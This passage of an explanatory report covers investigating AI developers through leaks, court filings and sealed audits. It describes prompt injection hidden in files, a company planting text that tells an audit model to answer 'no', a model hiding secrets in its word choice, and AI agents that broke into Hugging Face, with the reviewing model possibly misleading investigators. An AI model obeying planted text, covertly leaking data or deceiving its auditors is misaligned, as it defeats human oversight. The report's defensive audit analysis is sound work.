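Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had cited the journal in January 2026 when she let the case go ahead, writing that some entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", according to The Next Web. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's side had picked those entries from hundreds of pages of reflective writing full of self-doubt.

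The trial ended on May 18, 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jury decided that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and it did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The nine jurors were unanimous, but their verdict was only advisory. Gonzalez Rogers agreed with them and dismissed the case, WMOT (2026) reported. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

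A summary of the case could easily misreport the verdict as a finding that OpenAI kept its promises, or the judge's January remark as a finding that Brockman lied. The exhibits may not have been decisive. A week before the verdict, a Bloomberg Law reporter had seen no "smoking-gun" document (*Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

Nobody is known to have used a language model to analyse these exhibits. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) describes reading thousands of pages of unsealed evidence. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* describes doing the same after the trial, though some business registrations were only skimmed. At a page a minute, one person can read 5,000 pages in about two working weeks, so a model would save little time finding documents in a collection that small. It could help more with comparisons,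 such as listing every passage that both sides quoted and the words each left out.

### The messages in the news publishers' case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles to train AI models. In September 2026 the court unsealed a filing in which the publishers quote the companies' internal messages. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, called AI products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. That matters legally because courts consider harm to the market for the original when deciding whether copying was fair use.

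The Corvallis Advocate's *Court Documents Show Microsoft and Open AI Know They're Killing the News* (2026), a reprint of a Nieman Lab article, quotes more of the messages. Brockman told colleagues that OpenAI's model was "excellent at news". When someone mentioned a "hack" for getting around the Times's paywall, he replied "ah nice". According to an internal Microsoft document, the company's approach to content had started a "doom loop" that would damage both its models and the web. Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, wrote that millions of people would soon regard training large models on their work as theft.

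Microsoft replied that Hecht's comments were one employee's view and not the company's. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the 37-page brief that OpenAI filed on October 23 in response to the motion. OpenAI argues that training on the articles transformed them into something new, and that the publishers confuse training with the separate feature that lets ChatGPT browse the web for current news. It also denies bypassing paywalls. The court has not ruled on the motion.

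In *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports disagreement about how much the messages matter. One consultant thought Turley's words probably destroy the fair-use defence, while a lawyer thought them damaging but not decisive, since courts have still treated some AI training as transformative.

There is no documented case of anyone using a model to analyse these messages either. The closest example is Abu-Fadel's own article about OpenAI's emails, which an AI system drafted and a human editor revised. Several of its links carry a tag that ChatGPT attaches to links it supplies, so ChatGPT apparently helped by finding news coverage, not by reading the files.

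The public can't examine some of the most important records in the case. OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of word-for-word copying, or about one per 830,000 conversations. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. But the company keeps tens of billions of conversation logs, and if the sample is typical, every ten billion would contain about 12,000 instances. The count depends on how long a matching passage had to be, and it leaves out close paraphrases.

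### The files behind Project Lily

The third example is *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media based on leaked internal instruction guides, Slack channels, a rating system and real ChatGPT prompts. It showed that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. A contractor reads a prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then scores and criticises several possible answers. The screen doesn't show a username, but it sometimes includes a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can suggest where they live.

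OpenAI did not dispute the practice. It told 404 Media that software tries to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers. These replies are good evidence that the practice is real, though they don't authenticate each document.

Cox does not mention using a model to read the files, and no other such use is documented. The number of files is unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model would have helped.

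### Reading what a litigant chose

The Lily files passed through a source and then a newsroom, while in the two lawsuits each side selected the evidence that helped it. OpenAI's longer extracts from Brockman's journal are fairer than a single phrase, but OpenAI chose them too. A model asked to summarise only the publishers' motion will give only the publishers' side, so an investigator should record who selected each passage and look for the other side's version before giving anything to a model.

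Expert evidence needs the same treatment. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after the court granted a motion over their lawyers' failure to disclose that they had funded it.

In the publishers' case, the public mostly has fragments of messages inside a lawyer's brief, parts of which are still sealed. The messages before and after them, and often the date and recipients, are missing. Repeating the fragments can then introduce further errors, as two news reports about Hecht's messages show:

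| Message as The Corvallis Advocate quotes it | Later version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of people "will soon consider" the practice "an astonishing theft" | Katz: Hecht was "describing the alleged copying" as theft | A prediction about other people's opinions became Hecht's own description |
| "Almost no one intended" their work to be used this way | Walker (2026), in *OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make “Gazillions” After Feeding Model Journalists’ Work*: Microsoft admitted that "no one intended" it | The word "almost" disappeared, and one employee became the company |

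Researchers have measured the same errors in models' summaries, and here two professional reporters apparently made them. A program that searched the original for "no one intended" would find an exact match, even though the full phrase is "Almost no one intended". Hecht may well have thought the practice was theft, but an investigator would need to see the rest of the message before saying so.

The proper fix is to find the exhibit behind each quotation. Briefs normally cite exhibits by number, and a model can list those numbers beside the quotations in a table, showing which passages the public can read in full and which remain under seal. If the exhibit is sealed, the investigator should write that the publishers quote the message, since nobody outside the case can check it.

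### Messages that delete themselves

On February 2, 2026, OpenAI accused xAI of destroying evidence in a different lawsuit, in which xAI alleges that OpenAI is stifling competition. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026), OpenAI said that xAI had told employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete messages, even though xAI knew it was planning to sue. xAI does not seem to have responded publicly, though it may have done so in court. The accusation comes from xAI's opponent in the case, and a judge has yet to rule on it.

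OpenAI faces a similar accusation. In July 2026 the news publishers asked a judge to punish it for deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also say it hid for two years that it had tools for finding their articles in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers. Ray (2026) reported the same motion in *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*. OpenAI has rejected an earlier accusation from 2024, saying that a change the Times requested had wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive and that no data was lost. It says the Times secretly deleted evidence of how much the newspaper used OpenAI's models.

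If the July accusation is right, the 20 million conversations could have come only from the logs that survived. The accusation also suggests that a party suing an AI developer should request documents and ask what search tools the company has built for its own data.

Automatic deletion can mislead an investigator about when something happened. Suppose a company's chat messages are deleted after 30 days, and its lawyers switch off deletion on June 1 because of a lawsuit. The surviving chats begin in early May. A script that counts messages by month will find a sudden rise in May, and a model asked when staff started to worry about a product may answer May, even if they had been worrying all year in messages that no longer exist.

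Investigators should find out each messaging tool's deletion setting, and the date when deletion stopped, before drawing up a timeline. They can also search the surviving emails for phrases such as "let's take this to Signal", which point to conversations missing from the record. US federal judges can tell jurors to assume that lost messages were unfavourable, but only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. A reporter cannot make that assumption and can say only that the messages are gone.

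### Jargon, code names and files full of prompts

Technical words in these records often have narrower meanings than they seem to. The publishers' filing describes OpenAI's use of the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007 that the Times licensed for non-commercial use. OpenAI says it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the corpus. Fine-tuning is extra training on a selected set of examples after pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The denial therefore does not cover pretraining or other models, and a summary that reads "OpenAI denies training on the Times's archive" would overstate it.

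"Hack" is another example, since engineers use it for any quick workaround. Brockman's reply shows that he approved of a hack, but not that anyone used it to collect articles for training, which OpenAI denies. Only the records of the data collection could show whether anyone did.

Code names also make records hard to search and interpret. The name "Project Lily" gives no hint that the project involves people reading private conversations, so neither a keyword search for "privacy" nor a search by meaning is likely to find documents that use only the code name. A model may also have been trained before a product existed, or only on text that uses the product's public name. Investigators can compile a dated glossary of project names, internal model names and abbreviations from the documents and give it to the model with every question. A former employee will probably catch more mistakes in the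 glossary than a second model would.

AI companies' files also contain a lot of text written as instructions to a model. The guides for contractors describe what an excellent response looks like, and some of the ChatGPT users whose prompts 404 Media saw had asked the chatbot to keep the conversation to itself. A model reading these files may treat such a request as an instruction and leave the conversation out of its summary, which is an accidental form of prompt injection. Labelling the documents as quoted material may help but is not reliable. Investigators can test for the problem by adding a few harmless instructions of the same kind to the files and seeing whether the model follows them.

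### When the tool's maker is under investigation

The best-known chatbots come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI, so anyone investigating one of these companies will often be using a chatbot made by that company or a competitor. Uploading leaked files may give the company a copy of its own documents, and the model may be biased.

No published test seems to have measured whether a model treats its own developer more leniently when it reads that developer's internal files. The closest evidence is *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), in which Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji ran about 20,000 queries on four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. The preference vanished when the researchers used the models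 through a programming interface, where a model often doesn't recognise which one it is. When they told a model that it was a different one, it favoured the identity they had assigned.

Pairing words is very different from judging a memo, so this is weak evidence about investigations. But it is a good reason not to use a developer's own chatbot on its records. A biased reading would also be hard to notice, because the bias would probably appear as a milder verb or a missing detail.

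An investigator can test for the problem directly:

1. Choose 50 documents and have the model label each one against the written standard.
2. Replace the company, its products and its executives with invented names, and run the same instructions again.
3. List the documents whose labels changed, and note which version got the milder label.
4. Run the original version twice, to see how many labels change by chance.

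Suppose eight labels change when the names do, and all eight are milder under the real name. If the changes were random, all eight would go in the same direction only about once in 128 attempts. Such a result would be a strong reason to use another model. Finding no such pattern is less informative, because a model may recognise a famous dispute even without the names, especially if its training data included news coverage of it.

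Using models from several companies also helps, because their mistakes only partly overlap. But each company has a commercial interest, and models from two rivals of the accused company could be biased in the same direction. Disagreements between the models are useful for deciding which documents a person should read first.

Open-weight models let the investigator keep one exact version, so other people can repeat the test on it. They do not remove the conflict of interest, because GPT-OSS is made by OpenAI, Gemma by Google and Qwen by Alibaba. GPT-OSS would be a particularly poor choice for OpenAI's records, because in the laptop tests it invented the most when it already knew the subject.

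As a last safeguard, a person reads the original of every document that a finding depends on, along with a random sample of the documents that all the models set aside. Without the sample, a bias that the models share would go unnoticed.

News organisations may have business or legal ties to the AI developers they investigate. OpenAI lists more than 20 publications as partners, including Axios, The Atlantic and Vox Media, while the Times is suing it. The Times mentions the lawsuit in its stories about OpenAI, and OpenAI has complained about how prominently it does so. A note on how reporters used AI could likewise name the model's developer and any business deal the newsroom has with it.

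### The risk to insiders

On October 1, 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had parted ways with two safety researchers and a research programme manager. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the three had passed internal information, some of it about the design of OpenAI's systems, to an outside testing group (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information and broke company policy. It did not name the staff or the group.

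The public accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the case, including whether the information concerned a danger, whether the group had an agreement with OpenAI, and how the company found out. There is no evidence that OpenAI used its reported AI system for tracing leaks.

Still, the case matters to anyone who hopes to receive documents from inside an AI developer. The recipient was apparently a group that tests models, not a reporter or a competitor, and OpenAI had just promised to let outside testers examine its models sooner. An insider might reasonably have thought that this made sharing safer, but the three still lost their jobs. Whistleblower laws cover only some disclosures to some recipients, so an insider should get independent legal advice before passing anything on, even to people who share the company's stated aim of safety.

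The risk of exposing a source also depends on how many people could have known the information. Hundreds of contractors worked on prompt reviews at OpenAI, so a description of the general process would not identify anyone, but a single prompt may have reached only a few of them. 404 Media saw real prompts but quoted none, to protect its sources. Details of how a new model is built may be known to a few dozen people, and a reporter who publishes one of those details, or types it into the developer's own chatbot, may give the company a short list of suspects.

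## Inspecting an AI developer's records from the inside

Leaks and court filings show outsiders only the records that a source or a litigant chose to release. An auditor working with the company's permission can ask for the rest. But the files that show how a developer handles risk also hold trade secrets, personal data and details that would help a hacker, so companies give few outsiders access. Some researchers propose having a language model read the files and release only short answers to agreed questions.

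### What auditors need to read

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that testing a developer's models is not enough, because much of the risk comes from how the company makes decisions. They want auditors to see internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power. An appendix adds board minutes, approval emails, earlier compliance reviews and message threads about safety problems.

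Suppose a developer promises not to release a model until its safety team has approved it. The risk assessment shows what the team found, and the decision log shows who approved the release and when. If managers had set the launch date before the team began its tests, probably only the emails and meeting notes would show it.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, with very rough costs:

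| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of tests and, largely, the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of direct evidence from sampled areas | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Continuous access, including to internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
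| 4 | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all leading AI systems and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so continuous access to a developer's internal messages will not be possible soon.

A company's internal auditors face a similar choice about what to read. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the records into four groups: structural (such as policies), procedural (internal reports), operational (incident records and interviews) and technical (logs and code). Technical records allow a better audit but create the greatest security risk.

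### Clean rooms and clean teams

When companies plan to merge, the buyer's advisers can read the seller's secret files in a clean room, an isolated office or computer system. These advisers, called a clean team, stay out of any decision where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for auditing AI developers. Auditors would work at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops, under nondisclosure agreements, and different auditors would read different parts of the files.

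Human auditors read slowly and cannot choose to forget what they have read. An auditor who has learned how one developer trains its models may audit a competitor the following year.

OpenAI allowed roughly this kind of inspection after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They interviewed nine researchers and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond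 what the report points out. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The records included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The model missed a large amount of data when it prepared one chart, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It often wrote summaries from the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. One summary did not make clear that an agent's proposed change to a private Hugging Face project was malicious.

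The investigators thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without the model. They could not fully check its work, or rule out that it had deliberately misled them, since other copies of it had taken part in the hack. Their inspection is the best public evidence on how a model performs when it reads an AI developer's internal records.

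### Arrow's paradox and a reader that forgets

A company cannot make an auditor forget a secret. Economists call a similar problem Arrow's information paradox. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but no longer needs to pay after reading it.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses game theory to analyse what would change if the buyer could take a pill that erases chosen memories. A buyer who reads a secret, declines to buy it and takes the pill ends up in the same information set as a buyer who read a different secret, meaning that neither can tell which secret they read. The buyer can no longer act on the secret, so the seller can safely show it. This works only if the seller can see the buyer take the pill.

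Unlike a person, a language model keeps nothing from a document once someone deletes the text it was working on, unless the system saves a copy. In an audit, the system would keep the model's answers and delete its copy of the files. Schlegel and Sun suggest using sealed hardware to prove that the deletion happened.

The comparison with auditing is imperfect, because a seller wants the buyer to see how good the information is, while a company under audit may prefer that the reader miss something. Forgetting protects the company's secrets but doesn't make the company hand over the right files. The paper is also purely theoretical.

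### A sealed inspection, step by step

An inspection that combined these ideas could work like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on the questions, the exact model, its prompt and the permitted answers, such as yes, no and undetermined.
2. The company computes a hash of every file it will submit and signs the list.
3. A computer with sealed hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, starts the agreed program. The chip encrypts the program's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.
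4. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the hardware. Both sides check that the hash matches the software they agreed on. This check is called remote attestation.
5. The company encrypts the files so that only the sealed program can open them, and sends them in. The program rejects any file whose hash is not on the list.
6. The model reads the files and answers the questions. A simple filter blocks any output that is not a permitted answer.
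7. The program signs the answers together with the questions and the hash of the file list, so nobody can alter them later.
8. The program shuts down and erases its copy of the files and the model's notes.

An auditor might ask whether anyone on the safety team objected in writing before a particular release. If someone had, the auditor would learn that, but not who objected or why.

Sealed hardware also has weaknesses. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract data by timing a chip's memory accesses or by exploiting how processors predict which instruction comes next. Both sides must also trust the company that made the chip.

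### What 20 answers can reveal

The main attraction for the company is a firm limit on how much information can get out. With 20 questions and three permitted answers, there are 3^20 possible sets of answers, or about 3.5 billion. Information theory measures the most that such a set can convey in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities:

20 × log2 3 ≈ 20 × 1.585 ≈ 32 bits

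A computer typically uses that much space to store four letters. The limit applies no matter what the files contain, and even if the auditor chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

The limit restricts how much information an auditor can get, not how important it is. A single "yes" could reveal that a company ignored a warning. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one number from a thousand, so an auditor could use half the allowance to learn the approximate size of an unreleased model. The company therefore needs to approve the questions as well as limit their number. Repeated audits of twenty questions a month could reveal 380 bits in a year, more than enough for a typical 256-bit encryption key if the company carelessly approved questions about the key.

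The time a model takes to answer can also leak information. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes.

The limit would be nearly useless if the model could report its findings in free text. A model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, so one token can carry up to about 17 bits and a 300-token paragraph up to about 5,000. Ordinary prose conveys much less, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case, such as a manipulated model that hides a secret in its choice of words. A compromise is to let the model choose from 100 findings that both sides wrote in advance. Each choice reveals at most about 6.6 bits, and 20 choices reveal at most 133.

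An auditor who gets only short answers also cannot open the memo behind a "yes", read the rest of the thread or find out whether the writer was only guessing. A clean team could fix this by reading the passages behind each "yes". This puts people back in the process but gives them much less to read.

### How well it worked on computer code

Rowstron, who works at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has built the system closest to this design. An AI agent on the auditor's side breaks a large question into small ones. Another agent reads the private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. With four possible answers to each question, 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits of information.

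Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science projects, treating their code as secret. Two of the questions were fairly factual: whether the code did what the paper described, and whether there was good evidence that the results came from that code. The system answered "yes" to 37 of these 42 questions, and Rowstron looked at the five exceptions and thought they were correct. When the system received a randomly chosen wrong paper for each project, all 42 answers were "no".

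The other three questions were more subjective, such as whether the code seemed complete and tested. The answers should not have depended on which paper the system had, but by Rowstron's count 18 of 63 changed between the two runs. The system judged one project complete although its source files were empty shells, according to a Google coding tool that checked the results. The tool agreed with all 42 factual answers, but it used the same family of models as the system, so its agreement is weak evidence.

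The system also checked its own code against a draft of Rowstron's paper. The draft described a limit on questions, but the system found that Rowstron had not yet written the code for it. Auditors look for the same kind of gap between a company's stated policy and its practice.

Email is harder to judge than code, and a question like "Did anyone know of the risk?" is closer to the subjective questions than to the factual ones. Questions that begin "Is there any document" are especially risky because one false alarm among thousands of files is enough to produce a "yes", and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell that it rests on a single doubtful email.

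### When the company leaves files out

Neither sealed hardware nor the signed list of hashes can show whether the company submitted every file. If the company left out one damaging memo, the model could correctly answer "no" about the files it had, and the signature would still be valid.

METR looked for gaps in the transcripts it received by comparing them with a second set of records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and provided a much broader set after METR pointed out the limitation. METR then randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had posted on a shared message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could similarly pick 100 meetings from staff calendars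 and check whether the files include any record of them. Because both sets of records come from the company, this method is better at catching careless omissions than planned ones.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels and rewards for employees who report missing information, and think auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason. An employee who knows of a memo could give the auditor its date, and the auditor could add a question about it. But the company sees the questions, so a question about a memo that only five people received could expose the employee.

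Lawyers face the same problem in discovery, and *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (2022), by researchers at Northwestern University, shows what it would take to prove completeness. Suppose ten documents are scored from 1 to 10 for how closely they match a request, and 8, 9 and 10 are responsive. The company sends all ten to a neutral third party and marks those three as responsive. The third party then looks for critical documents, meaning unmarked ones that could still be responsive given the labels of all the others. Only number 7 is critical, so the requesting lawyers see 7, 8, 9 and 10. If they agree that number 7 is not responsive, they know that nothing below it is either, and numbers 1 to 6 stay private.

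Suppose the company tries to hide number 8 by marking only 9 and 10 as responsive. Number 8 becomes the critical document, so the lawyers see it and label it responsive, and a court agrees. That leaves no confirmed non-responsive document to mark the boundary, so the third party has to release all ten, including seven irrelevant ones. If the company had told the truth, it would have disclosed only one irrelevant document.

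The paper proves that any method that guarantees delivery of every responsive document must reveal at least the critical ones. The proof assumes that a clean boundary separates responsive documents from the rest, which is doubtful for questions about what a company knew. In the opioid comparison, the overlap between the expert and the first-pass reviewers was only 0.322. The method also assumes that the third party receives every document. The paper argues that a duty to hand over everything is easier to enforce than a duty to hand over relevant documents, because it leaves the company no room for judgement. It suggests that a firm that already stores the company's email could act as the third party.

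A sealed computer could play that role, but the auditor would have to trust the model's labels unless people checked the critical documents. Checking them would require the company to reveal some irrelevant files, and the 32-bit limit would no longer apply.

### Planted text and the choice of model

A company could add text to its files that tells the model to answer "no". Rowstron accepts that the system cannot prevent this and relies on the record that tampering leaves. The company must add the text before it makes the list of hashes, and it must sign a log of everything the model read. The auditor can also ask the model whether the files contain such instructions. However, the detailed log is encrypted with the company's key, so the auditor would need a court order or the company's cooperation to read it, and might never have a reason to seek either after receiving a false "no".

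Remote attestation proves which model ran, but not that the model is unbiased. An auditor may distrust a model made by the company under investigation, while the company may not want a competitor's model to read its files. In Rowstron's prototype, the audited party supplies the account for the commercial model, so if OpenAI were audited, it could choose an OpenAI model to inspect its records.

An open-weight model avoids some of this, because both sides can test it beforehand on a practice collection that has known answers and includes some planted instructions. If they use two models from different makers, they can record the answer as "undetermined" whenever the models disagree. The auditor should decide in advance how many undetermined answers would count as a failed inspection. Otherwise, the company could benefit from confusing files.

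### What exists and what is only proposed

Parts of the design already work. Microsoft offers a service that runs a language model in sealed hardware and publishes a policy listing the versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Brundage and colleagues describe a pilot in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used sealed Nvidia chips and software from the privacy group OpenMined to evaluate small models not in commercial use.

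Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*, 2025) ran standard tests on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in Amazon's sealed hardware. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. At that speed, reading a million tokens of documents would take more than six days. Most of the slowdown came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that sealed graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times, and Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which such chips lost no more than 7 percent of their speed.

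| Part of the design | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| A language model in sealed hardware | Commercial service |
| Testing a developer's model in sealed hardware | Pilot on small models |
| A model that reads private files and gives only fixed answers | Prototype tested on code |
| Proof that the company submitted every file | No method |
| A sealed inspection of a developer's emails and minutes | No public example |

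Rowstron's prototype simulated the sealed hardware and sent text from the files to Google's Gemini model over the internet, so it tested whether fixed answers can be useful but not whether the files would stay secret.

### What the law requires

Illinois will be the first US state to require AI developers to let an outside auditor read their records. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The audit covers compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer beyond the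 fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

The public will see only a summary and a redacted report, which the developer must publish within 30 days and send to the state, according to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology supplier. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep that report until five years after it stops deploying the model, so a litigant might be able to request it in discovery. DLA Piper also notes that auditors must follow the developer's security rules, which could give the developer a say in whether an auditor may use a language model on the files.

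California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the Hugging Face hack did not qualify. The law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

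Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and other information from makers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine those that do not comply. The article gives reporters and private auditors no access. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models asks companies to make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage serious risks, according to Gomez and colleagues. The code does not require an outside auditor.

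Whistleblower protections vary as well:

| Place | Protection for employees of AI developers |
|---|---|
| California | They can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees |
| New York | None in the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law |
| Illinois | An anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, and a state hotline |
| European Union | Protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act |

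An internal channel does not help an employee who takes documents to outsiders, as OpenAI accused three staff members of doing in October 2026.

### Developers' objections

According to Goyal and colleagues, developers mainly object that access would expose trade secrets and personal data. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers also lobbied against whistleblower protection laws, arguing that such laws could reveal trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted whistleblower policies. The concern is reasonable, since training methods are valuable and security details could help thieves. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. A sealed inspection, if it worked, would further weaken the objection because the auditor would never see the files.

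The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that no credible independent audit industry exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. This objection is harder to answer, because Brundage and colleagues agree that the field needs more trained auditors, an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee the auditors. If audits become compulsory before these exist, companies may pay for superficial ones.

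Voluntary inspections have a different weakness, because the company can decide not to invite the auditors back. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement when drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The Illinois law requires an auditor, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.
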